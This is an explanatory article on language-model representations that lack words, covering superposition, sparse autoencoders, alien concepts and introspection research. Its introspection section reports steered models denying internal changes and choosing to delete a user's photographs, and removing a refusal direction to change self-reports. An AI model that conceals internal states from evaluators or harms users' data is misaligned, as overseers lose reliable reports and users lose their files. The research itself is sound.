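# Language-Model Representations That Have No Words in Human Language

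## What it means for an internal state to have no word

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes each next word using long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Often they can describe a pattern in the numbers in ordinary language, such as one that appears whenever a text concerns a particular city, uses the past tense, or contains a programming bug. But training shapes these patterns by rewarding good answers, so a pattern that helps produce them can survive whether or not anyone has a name for what it tracks.

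The possibility that an internal state has no word matters in practice when someone questions a model about itself. If an evaluator asks a model what is going on inside it, the reply may not mention a state the evaluator cares about. The state may be absent, or it may be present but training has taught the model to deny such things. It may also affect what the model does without being able to affect what the model says about itself. Or it may be able to affect those self-reports, but the language the model answers in has no expression for it. The transcript is the same in all four cases. Telling them apart takes evidence from inside the network, so it helps to start with what the network contains.

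### Activations, features and superposition

A model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes this vector as a shared memory. At the first layer, the vector encodes little beyond the identity of the current token. By the last layer, one fixed matrix can turn it into a score for every possible next token. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one position. In OLMo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, each residual-stream activation is 5,120 numbers long.

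Each of those numbers means very little on its own. Researchers look for *features*, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the model represents. The leading hypothesis is that features correspond to directions. If the activation is drawn as an arrow in a space of 5,120 dimensions, then the further it extends along the direction for "past tense", the more strongly the model represents past tense at that point in the text. When several features are present, their arrows add up. An early example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

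In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any property of the input that humans can understand. They were reluctant to do so because a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might discover some chemical structure that nobody understands at first. Their preferred definition, a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, does not require the feature to have a name.

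A space with 5,120 dimensions has room for only 5,120 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model has to represent more features than that. In *superposition*, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, which means that measuring one feature also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

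Suppose an activation has only two numbers but represents three features, A, B and C. Their directions are as far apart as a plane allows, 120 degrees from one another: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). We read off how much of a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others.

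Now suppose a text contains A and nothing else. The activation is (1, 0). The reading for A is 1, as it should be, but the readings for B and C are −0.5 each, although neither is there. That is the interference. A network can clean it up with a ReLU, an operation that replaces every negative number with zero, and then the readings are exactly right. With more than one feature present the repair fails:

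| Present in the text | Activation | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a text contains both A and B, each appears at half its true strength. When it contains all three, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as for a text that contains none of them.

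The trade-off is worthwhile because the features are rare. If each feature occurs in one text out of a hundred, independently of the others, then only about one in a hundred of the texts that contain any of the three contains more than one. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and then recover them, and varied how rare the features were. With five features and two dimensions, the networks kept only the two most important features, at right angles, when all the features were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement is the triangle above.

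Elhage and colleagues used toy networks and synthetic data, and thought it very unclear how much of what they found would generalise to real networks. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) has since proved, for the toy case, that when a network uses its full capacity, its features divide into separate subspaces and spread out evenly within each, as the triangle does in the plane. The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so in a real model with thousands of dimensions, a pair of features can overlap far less than A and B do here.

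### Sparse autoencoders

The toy case starts from known directions, but in a real model researchers have only the activations. Even without knowing the directions, someone who plotted enough of the toy network's activations would see that most fall along three spokes, because few texts contain more than one of the features. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to find such spokes in spaces too large to plot.

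It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each entry in a large learned dictionary. The decoder tries to rebuild x from those numbers. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the following form to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized production model:

```
encoder:   fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)
decoder:   x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ
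loss:      ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖      (averaged over many activations)
```

For entry i, eᵢ is the direction the encoder compares with the activation, dᵢ is the direction the decoder adds back, and bᵢ and c are learned offsets. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises every active entry at a rate λ, which pushes most of the fᵢ to exactly zero. Each fᵢ is multiplied by the length of dᵢ because otherwise making the fᵢ tiny and the dᵢ long would reduce the penalty to almost nothing. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values for each activation, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*.

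One entry in the dictionary is a *latent*. Many papers, including the one on Claude 3 Sonnet, call the latents themselves features, which is confusing because a latent is something the SAE has learned, while a feature is something the model represents. The two can differ even in the toy case, if A and B often occur together. Rebuilding (0.5, 0.87) from a latent for A and a latent for B incurs two units of penalty. A spare latent pointing straight at (0.5, 0.87) rebuilds it equally well and incurs only one. Training would tend to settle on the spare latent, although the network itself has only A, B and C.

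Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream at the middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the reconstructions recovered at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The SAEs therefore missed up to 35% of the variance, and labelling their latents cannot name that part. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

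### Overlap, fragments and alien concepts

People can have a word for a feature that a network stores in superposition, because superposition concerns only how the network packs its features. The best-known latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is an example. Its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic reported that it responds to pictures of the bridge and to discussions of it in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek.

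The name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the latent less well than it first appears. The latent also activates more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes on the work, argues that most of the time the latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. A label based on a latent's strongest examples may therefore not describe most of the text that activates it.

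Other states have no word because they are only fragments of a representation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No word covers that assortment, but there is little reason to think the model has a single concept of it. The neuron's activation reveals little by itself, but combined with the activations of neighbouring neurons it helps to identify features that do have names, such as Arabic script. Similarly, if the first number in the toy network's activation is −0.5, the text may contain B or C, and the second number is needed to tell which. States that help to represent concepts without representing one on their own are called *subconceptual*, a term that goes back to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky.

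Some mixtures that look arbitrary from outside, however, are distinctions the network really draws rather than fragments. Bricken and colleagues considered a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive situations, each calling for a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to only one situation, and about 0.7 if it responds to two without distinguishing between them. Training can therefore favour a neuron for "first or second situation" even without superposition.

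An *alien concept*, unlike a fragment, is a complete concept that the model uses as a unit. It occurs under its own conditions and has its own effects, but humans have no matching concept. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reserves the term for concepts that cannot be translated into human terms at all. Asking for a name is a mistake with a fragment but reasonable with an alien concept, even though nobody can provide one. The two can look alike to a researcher, who in both cases sees a number that rises and falls for no reason anyone can state. Failure to label a neuron or a latent is therefore weak evidence that a model has concepts humans lack.

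### Four grades of wordlessness

An internal state can fall anywhere between having a plain name and being alien. One workable way to grade a state is by what a person would need in order to predict when it will be present for texts they haven't yet seen.

1. A phrase suffices. Human languages are full of such lexical gaps. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the Dutch *gezelligheid*, the warmth and cosiness of a social setting, and the Korean *jeong*, an affection that develops only over time. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue where English makes do with an adjective. Language models offer drier cases. Researchers tracing how a model adds 36 and 59, in work that Peng and colleagues review, found a unit that is active for sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50. No language has a word for that, and none needs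 one. A model asked about such a state could in principle answer with the phrase.

2. Only a technical or mathematical description suffices. Some models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and the geometry of the circle takes part in the model's calendar arithmetic. Each day has a name, but the state as a whole is a position on a loop, in a particular plane of the activation space. A reader with some mathematics can use that description to predict activations. A model that answers "Friday" has named the point and left out the circle.

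3. Only examples or a coined word suffice. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, had concepts that no chess book contained. Schut and colleagues, whose 2023 study Hewitt and colleagues discuss, extracted some of them and taught them to four top grandmasters with example positions. The players could learn the concepts without anyone first defining them. Once people share a concept in this way they can give it a word, though the word is useless to anyone who has not been through the examples.

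4. Nothing that humans can use suffices. The usual illustration is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which startled expert players and came in a game that AlphaGo won. Hewitt and colleagues, writing nine years later, judged that the general concept behind the move was still to be understood.

Move 37 is at best a candidate for the fourth grade, because a move that nobody understands yet may still be understandable. The chess study shows that a concept can leave the grade once somebody finds a way to teach it. It is hard to confirm that any example belongs in the grade, since a successful explanation would rule it out and a failed one shows only that one attempt failed.

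One could doubt that the fourth grade has any members. Hewitt and colleagues concede to their critics that any concept may have a natural-language description, if the description can be long and cumbersome. They reply that length matters, because someone who lacked the word "house" and had to spell out the idea every time could hardly go on to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Their argument extends to the model itself. In one sense, the weights and activations already completely describe every state in a model, but no one supposes that having them amounts to understanding the network. A description is no longer enough once it is too long for a person to hold in mind and apply to a new text. That limit depends on the reader, so the boundaries between the grades will move with the audience's training and patience.

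Researchers can study a state without being able to describe it. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish locating a state from interpreting it. Researchers can find a direction, label it with a serial number, record when it is active, add or remove it, and measure how the model's behaviour changes, all without knowing what the direction represents.

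### A missing word and a missing route

A state can also have a word and still not be *reportable*, that is, able to influence what the model says when someone asks about its own state. The clearest case so far is pain. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other closely related states in open models of the Llama and Qwen families. Ferrara added this direction to the models' activations during neutral tasks, then asked whether anything had changed, with "pain" among the possible answers. Qwen2.5-32B never chose "pain" in 2,880 trials. But with the pain direction added, the same model chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% when Ferrara added a sadness direction instead. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained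 on activations, could also distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy at the position where the report begins.

"Pain" is the researchers' label and may be a poor one. When Ferrara had steered models complete the words "I feel", the pain direction produced expressions of guilt and worthlessness, and none of the 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. The state may therefore lack a proper name. But a model should still be able to report that something has changed, even if the state is badly named, and the unmodified Qwen2.5-32B answered that nothing had changed in all 17,640 reports. Ferrara also trained a small add-on for the 7-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, and with it they reported the state correctly on every held-out task. These models had both the information and the vocabulary but lacked a connection from one to the other. Similarly, in Ferrara's earlier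 study, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), none of eight open models could say better than chance whether someone had altered its computation, although its activations contained the information it needed to answer.

Such failures can depend on the stage of training and the layer involved. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that requires almost no vocabulary. The model reads nine numbered sentences and answers with a digit to identify the one whose internal representation the experimenters have perturbed. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a probe picked out the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. The released base version reached 89.6% when the perturbation was at the first layer, but only 37.7% when it was at layer 6 with the same relative strength. A probe also performed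 well above chance on a network with random, untrained weights, so a probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe extracts.

Asking a model about a property can change whether the model has access to it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages whose next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied one, so its computation used the part of speech, but "adjective" was missing from the J-space, the component of an activation that disposes a model to say particular words. When they asked the model what part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared in the J-space and the model answered correctly. A property's absence from the J-space during ordinary work therefore doesn't mean that the model would fail to report it when asked.

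Conversely, a state could conceivably have a route into a model's reports but no word. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the thought and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald, whose results Rubin and colleagues summarise, found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content. A model might report a state with no name similarly, correctly saying that something is there and then guessing wrongly what it is or saying nothing more.

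A language model may also fail to name a state because it is unwilling to, meaning that it has a trained habit of refusing or denying. Researchers can test for this habit by removing it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) deleted the direction that produces refusals from the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Much of the model's earlier failure to report the concepts therefore came from training in denial, since the signal was present and could affect its answer. To measure naming separately from willingness, they also began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, and let it fill in what the thought was about. Removing the habit does not always lead a model to name the state. Ferrara ran Qwen models with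 an add-on that removes the trained denial of feelings, and they still did not name the injected pain. The 7-billion-parameter version only shifted towards one unemotional answer, which it also gave when Ferrara had injected nothing.

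## What to expect before measuring: arguments that such states are common or rare

How much an evaluator can learn from a failed label depends on how common wordless states are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attempts to describe a latent always fail when it stands for an alien concept, and fail 30% of the time when it stands for an ordinary one. If 1% of latents are alien, about 3% of the failures come from alien latents. If 30% of latents are alien, 59% of the failures do. Nobody has measured the real percentage, so people have tried to estimate it by arguing from what they know about networks, languages and minds.

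Some of these arguments are about alien concepts, and others are only about states that a phrase or a formula could describe. Several that seem to support the existence of alien concepts support only a weaker claim.

### Computation below the level of concepts

The oldest argument predates language models and comes from Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). The paper discusses networks of simple units as models of the human mind, focusing on what Smolensky called the intuitive processor, the machinery behind perception, fluent speech and practised skill.

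1. Each unit does only a simple numerical operation, such as adding up its weighted inputs and transforming the total.
2. If each unit stood for a concept that has a word, operations this simple might explain how quickly people name words, but not how they answer questions or judge grammar.
3. People do answer questions and judge grammar, and by hypothesis they use a network of such units to do it.
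4. So the units do not stand for concepts that have words. A concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

Smolensky's example is a network that Rumelhart and McClelland trained to turn English verbs into the past tense. The modeller thinks in terms of "go" and "went", but the network works on many features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Smolensky inferred that a complete, formal and precise account of the processing is generally feasible only at the level of the units. Accounts in terms of concepts also exist, but they are incomplete, qualitative or approximate.

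Smolensky put these forward as hypotheses, declined to argue for their truth, and thought a substantial test was probably at least a decade away. Applied to a language model, they imply that wordless states are common, but these states are subconceptual fragments, and every pattern large enough to be a concept could still have a name. The past-tense feature even has a technical description, because the modellers borrowed it from phonetics. Since Smolensky was describing people, the argument cannot by itself show that a model has concepts that people lack.

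Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defended the rival view that minds use a "language of thought", whose symbols combine somewhat as words do. In such a system, one could hope to name the parts one at a time. Smolensky's position leaves some room for this, since in *Subsymbolic Computation Theory for the Human Intuitive Processor* he assumed that symbolic functions and grammars can describe important parts of what the intuitive processor computes. His 1988 argument still implies that words can describe a network's computation only with limited accuracy.

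### Missing counterparts

Hewitt and colleagues start from the stronger premise that some concepts belong only to machines and others only to humans. They expect that even concepts the two seem to share would differ on careful inspection. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single neuron whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give the neuron's concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

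They also defend the premise against the reply that larger models will come to share our concepts automatically. With its unstated step filled in, the defence is this:

1. Models already react to things that people cannot reason about, as when a change to one meaningless word in a prompt drastically changes the response.
2. Future models will exceed human performance in more areas.
3. A system that does what people cannot do must be using concepts that people do not have.
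4. So the gap will persist, and will probably widen.

The third step is the weak one. A calculator beats everybody at multiplication without using any concept that is missing from a school textbook. A program can also outperform people by searching further or remembering more. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture associated with Erdős's unit-distance problem. Outside mathematicians then checked and analysed the argument, according to Pierucci and colleagues, so people could follow it even though nobody had reached the result before. The states that produced the argument may still have had no names, but the example shows that superhuman output is poor evidence of that. As for the sentiment neuron, two people's notions of sentiment also differ in borderline cases, and a longer phrase can often state the difference.

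Researchers can count the words in one human language that have no counterpart in another. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, define a lexical gap as a concept with no single-word equivalent in the other language, even if a phrase can express it. They studied Korean and English emotion adjectives. Of the 228 Korean adjectives they kept, 19 (8%) had no English equivalent, and of the 262 English ones, 27 (10%) had no Korean equivalent. These percentages are somewhat too high because the researchers had dropped words with several translations.

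They then placed each word in the frame "I am X", or its Korean counterpart, took the vectors that bilingual models computed for it, and found its nearest neighbour in the other language. They did this in 4,000 variants of the vector space for each direction of translation. The words without an equivalent had weaker matches than the words with one in 94% of the variants from Korean to English and 97% from English to Korean, so the lack of an equivalent word can be measured in a model's representations.

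By analogy, these gaps between languages make the mildest grade of wordlessness likely in models, but they don't make alien concepts more likely. The argument is that if two groups of people with the same senses lack words for some of each other's concepts, a model, which has no senses like ours, should have many concepts that no human language has a word for. But every gap word in the study is a word in some human language, and a phrase can usually explain it, as "sunlight filtering through trees" explains the Japanese *komorebi*. A model that has learned both languages could even answer an English question with the Korean word. Emotion words also align less well across languages than other words do, so the percentages probably overstate the gaps in ordinary vocabulary.

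### What the methods can find

Researchers keep finding familiar concepts in language models, such as refusal, sentiment and grammatical number, though one might expect them to find alien concepts often if these were common. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has encountered aliens in so large a universe.

Those who expect such states to be common argue that researchers have mostly used methods that could not have found them. Training a probe requires labelled examples. Other methods start from a personality trait described in words, or compare each unit with a fixed list of visual categories. A method that starts from a label can only find states that match it. If researchers test a model for 200 human concepts and find 180, they learn that the model has 90% of those concepts, but not what share of the model's concepts humans have.

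This removes a reason to think alien concepts are rare, but it doesn't give a reason to think they are common. Sparse autoencoders avoid part of the problem because training one requires no labels, although researchers still tend to judge the result by whether they can label the latents. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that using a sparse autoencoder also commits the researcher to the view that features are sparse and lie along directions. The autoencoder could miss a concept that the model stores in some other shape, or split it across several latents.

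### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue formally that there are more distinctions than descriptions. They consider one site in a network, such as one layer at one token position, and call the set of its possible states Z. A property, such as "the model is representing Paris", divides Z into states that have it and states that lack it, so every property corresponds to a subset of Z. They treat activations as real numbers of unlimited precision, which makes Z infinite. A description is any finite string of symbols, in words, mathematics or code.

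```
properties:               P(Z), the set of all subsets of Z
descriptions:             L, the set of all finite strings over a countable alphabet
describable properties:   D, the subsets of Z that some string in L picks out

1.  L is countable, so D is at most countable.
2.  Z is infinite, so P(Z) is uncountable (by Cantor's theorem).
3.  So P(Z) contains properties that are not in D.
```

A set is countable if one can arrange its members in a list, first, second, third and so on, that eventually reaches each of them. Finite strings over a finite alphabet are countable because one can list the shortest first. To see why the properties are not, suppose that P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on are all the describable ones, and pick a different state for each: z₁, z₂, z₃. Now build a new property Q. State z₁ has Q if and only if it lacks P₁, state z₂ has Q if and only if it lacks P₂, and so on down the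 list. Q differs from every property on the list in at least one state, so no description picks it out. (The recipe for Q looks like a description itself. But it relies on a complete list of what every string in the language picks out, and a language that could define that list for itself would contradict itself.)

The proof is valid, but real models have finite precision. If each of the 5,120 numbers in an OLMo 3 32B activation occupies 16 bits, Z has N = 2^81,920 states, a number more than 24,000 digits long, and there are 2^N properties. One can describe any property in N bits by marking which states have it, so none is indescribable in principle. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and argue instead from the length of the descriptions. Fewer than one property in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than this marking, so the description of almost every property is too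 long to write down.

The argument also applies to any system with continuous states. The temperature of a cup of tea is a real number, so by the same three steps the tea has properties nobody could describe. No one concludes that tea has alien concepts, because the tea doesn't use those properties. The proof doesn't establish which properties a model uses, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. They count an internal structure as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and takes part in the model's computation, and they call it an empirical question whether any representation lies outside human concepts. One of their examples is the point halfway between a model's vectors for love and for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Any vector space contains such midpoints, and this one would matter only if the model's later computation did something distinctive with it.

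The weights of a stored network are a finite file, so any property the network computes has a finite description, namely the part of the file that computes it. No stored network could therefore compute a property without a finite description.

Locating a state, which Pierucci and colleagues call designation, is different from interpreting it. A string such as "direction 4,071 exceeds 2.5" designates a property without interpreting it. An alien concept would be a state that researchers could designate but not interpret. The proof shows that there are properties nobody could even designate, so it does not address the gap that matters to an evaluator, which is between designating a state and interpreting it. At most, the proof counters the view that every possible distinction must have a description.

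### Human text and shared abstractions

The best reason to expect few alien concepts in a language model is that it learned from human language. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) provides the first three steps of this argument, though the paper is about intelligence rather than alien concepts.

1. The vocabulary of a language holds thousands of abstractions that people have worked out over generations.
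2. Training makes a model good at predicting text that people wrote with those abstractions.
3. To predict such text well, the model has to recover the structure behind it, which is the world as humans perceive and divide it.
4. So most of what the model represents will match human concepts.

Number words illustrate the first step. Few people could invent them, children learn them easily, and people who grow up without them struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers.

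The fourth step does not follow strictly from the third. Lupyan and colleagues, paraphrasing a joke from social media, say that ChatGPT does "whatever it takes" to predict the next token. Much of that involves human concepts, but a model also predicts better by using regularities in text that no writer intended or noticed. It may also need intermediate steps that no writer took, such as the one represented by the unit for sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50. Pierucci and colleagues, who would like to find alien concepts, agree that training on human text should produce a substantial overlap with human categories, and dispute only that the overlap must be complete.

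The argument weakens when training rewards something other than predicting text. In work that Pierucci and colleagues review, Lee, Cho and Kiela found that agents which had learned to communicate in human language drifted away from it once a non-linguistic reward drove their training. Kottur and colleagues trained agents that solved a shared task almost perfectly using a protocol that people could hardly interpret. These were small systems built to communicate with one another, and drift in their messages is not the same as drift in their internal concepts. Still, developers have less reason to rely on the fourth step when they train a language model heavily on task success than when they train it on text alone.

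The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, holds that most of the world can be summarized with little information, and that many kinds of learners, including humans and neural networks, settle on roughly the same summaries. A gas, for example, has far too many molecules to track, but its temperature, pressure and volume carry nearly everything about it that matters at a distance. If the hypothesis is right, a model's concepts should mostly be ones that people have or could acquire. People may not have all of them yet. Temperature was a good summary of a gas long before anybody had the concept, and a model might learn another such summary before people do.

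### Whether representations converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a related idea that is easier to measure. It holds that as models grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture and whether they learned from images or text. For this to imply that alien concepts are rare, human minds must also be close to that model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a testable prediction from this assumption. If brains share the representation that models are approaching, larger and more competent models should match brain activity more closely.

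Huh and colleagues' evidence came from captioned images. They gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, listed each item's nearest neighbours in each model, and counted the neighbours that appeared on both lists. The overlap grew as the models became more capable.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that such comparisons can give larger models higher scores even when the representations have nothing in common. For scores that use all the similarities between items at once, the score expected by chance rises with the width of the models relative to the number of items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two 30-layer models have 900 chances to produce a high score.

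To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model so that images and captions no longer corresponded. They repeated the whole comparison many times with shuffled items, including the search for the best pair of layers, and counted a score only to the extent that it exceeded the shuffled scores. After this correction, the global convergence largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the exact distances between them. Chance matters much less for neighbours because, with ten neighbours per item and a thousand items, unrelated models share only about 1% of their neighbours.

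The correction may have removed too much. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that it can erase a global trend when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers, because the chance level of that maximum grows with the effective dimension of the representations. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through the model or at the end, the corrected trend kept its sign. Global convergence is therefore an open question, while the evidence for agreement about neighbours is stronger. However, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that even there, similarity of structure alone can make an accidental correlation look like a shared representation.

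Even models that converged fully could have alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues observe that two models trained separately could arrive at the same distinction without any human having a concept for it. The comparison also uses captioned pictures, so it mostly samples content that people can put into words, much as probes do.

### Whether people could understand whatever a model uses

Other arguments for rarity start from human abilities. One is that phrases can express what single words do not, so a missing word is at most an inconvenience. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion ordered pairs, more than 70 for each of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. But assigning a pair to a latent only labels it. A phrase that explains the latent has to make sense to people who have never seen the list of labels, by combining concepts they already have, as "half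 woman, half fish" explains a mermaid to anyone who knows about women and fish. The argument therefore assumes that all of a model's concepts can be broken down into familiar ones, which is exactly what the two sides disagree about.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* states the optimistic position most explicitly. Its "no alien concepts" conjecture is that general intelligences built from neural networks have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and beyond human understanding. It then widens the conjecture into a principle of explanatory optimism. The strong version is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class", and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. Both allow people plenty of time, good explanations and aids to memory.

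This idea is based on an analogy with universality in computing. Any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs, given enough time and memory, and perhaps any mind of a certain kind can likewise grasp any other's explanations. But running a program is not the same as understanding it, just as having a model's weights is not the same as understanding the model. The complexity class is also still undefined, so a defender could dismiss any counterexample as belonging to a different class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state that they offer no arguments that either principle is true. They stress that interpretability could not succeed if the weak one were false, which gives researchers a reason to hope it is true but is not evidence that it is.

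Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that nobody can make sense of a set of concepts wholly unlike our own. If his argument worked, it would supply some evidence about how common such states are.

1. Concepts go with languages, so a wholly different set of concepts would belong to a language that we could not translate at all.
2. To count as a rival way of describing the world, that language would have to be largely true.
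3. We have no grasp of what truth is for a language apart from translation. "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and whoever says so has just translated it.
4. So "largely true but not translatable" describes nothing that we understand.

Davidson accepted that one language may have a predicate that nothing in another matches, and that people can recognise the gap because so much else translates. His argument therefore doesn't exclude a model with a few hundred alien concepts among millions of familiar ones. At most it excludes a model whose concepts are all alien, which is unlikely for a model that writes fluent English. The argument's first premise is also doubtful for networks, because researchers can show that a state matters by altering it and watching the behaviour change, without translating anything. For human languages, *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that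 the step from "no untranslatable languages" to "no alternative conceptual schemes" rests on an equivocation.

Davidson had also said in passing that he would neglect asymmetries, cases where one side can understand the other but not the reverse. Thomas Nagel's reply, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), depends on such a case. Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. We could translate their language, but they could never grasp general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If one of them argued that concepts beyond their reach made no sense, we would know they were wrong, and other beings might have concepts beyond our reach in the same way. The case makes the possibility of alien concepts intelligible, but it doesn't indicate how often a network trained on human writing would have one.

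### What each side predicts

Much of what the two sides have shown is compatible. A model very probably has many states that only a phrase, a formula or a rough approximation describes, and its training on human text probably ties most of its larger concepts to ones that people recognise. The two sides disagree about the remainder, and no argument so far gives an estimate of its size. The counting argument leads to no prediction, since it would hold whatever the model had learned. The other arguments lead to different predictions about how results should change when researchers vary the conditions of a test.

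| What researchers vary | If alien concepts are common | If alien concepts are rare |
|---|---|---|
| The quality and length of descriptions | Improvement levels off, and some states that clearly affect behaviour remain undescribed | Failures keep shrinking, and the states still undescribed have little effect or come from the method |
| The ability of the model | More capable models have a larger share of states that resist description | The share stays level or falls |
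| The kind of training | Models trained only to predict text have such states too | They appear mainly in models that learned from rewards or from playing against themselves |
| Which model they examine | The same undescribed state turns up in models trained separately | States that several models share have descriptions |

The two sides also predict different self-reports from models. Suppose researchers have dealt with any trained tendency to deny having such states and have confirmed that a state can influence the model's answers. If alien concepts are rare, the model should usually name the state correctly or give a phrase that lets a person predict when it occurs. If they are common, the model should reliably detect many states but describe each one differently every time, with no description that predicts when the state occurs in new texts.

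## Testing whether a feature can be described in words

Both sides make predictions about how often descriptions fail, so researchers need a way to tell a good description from a bad one. They usually test whether a description lets someone predict which new texts activate the latent. SAEs have too many latents for people to test by hand, so researchers use language models for nearly all of this work, in a procedure called *automated interpretation*.

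### From activating texts to a score

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step version of this test that several later studies adapt.

1. Collect texts. The researchers ran Gemma 2 9B over ten million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent was active. In an SAE with about 131,000 latents, 15% were never active in this sample, so there was nothing to describe them from.
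2. Write a description. For each latent, a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. It wrote a short description of what the excerpts had in common.
3. Score the description. A model acting as judge receives the description and some new texts, and predicts where the latent is active.

The prediction in the third step can take several forms. In *detection*, the judge says whether the latent is active anywhere in a text. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the text are marked, and the judge says whether they are the ones that activate the latent. In *simulation*, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the judge predicts how strongly the latent is active on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Simulation costs at least five times as much as the other two.

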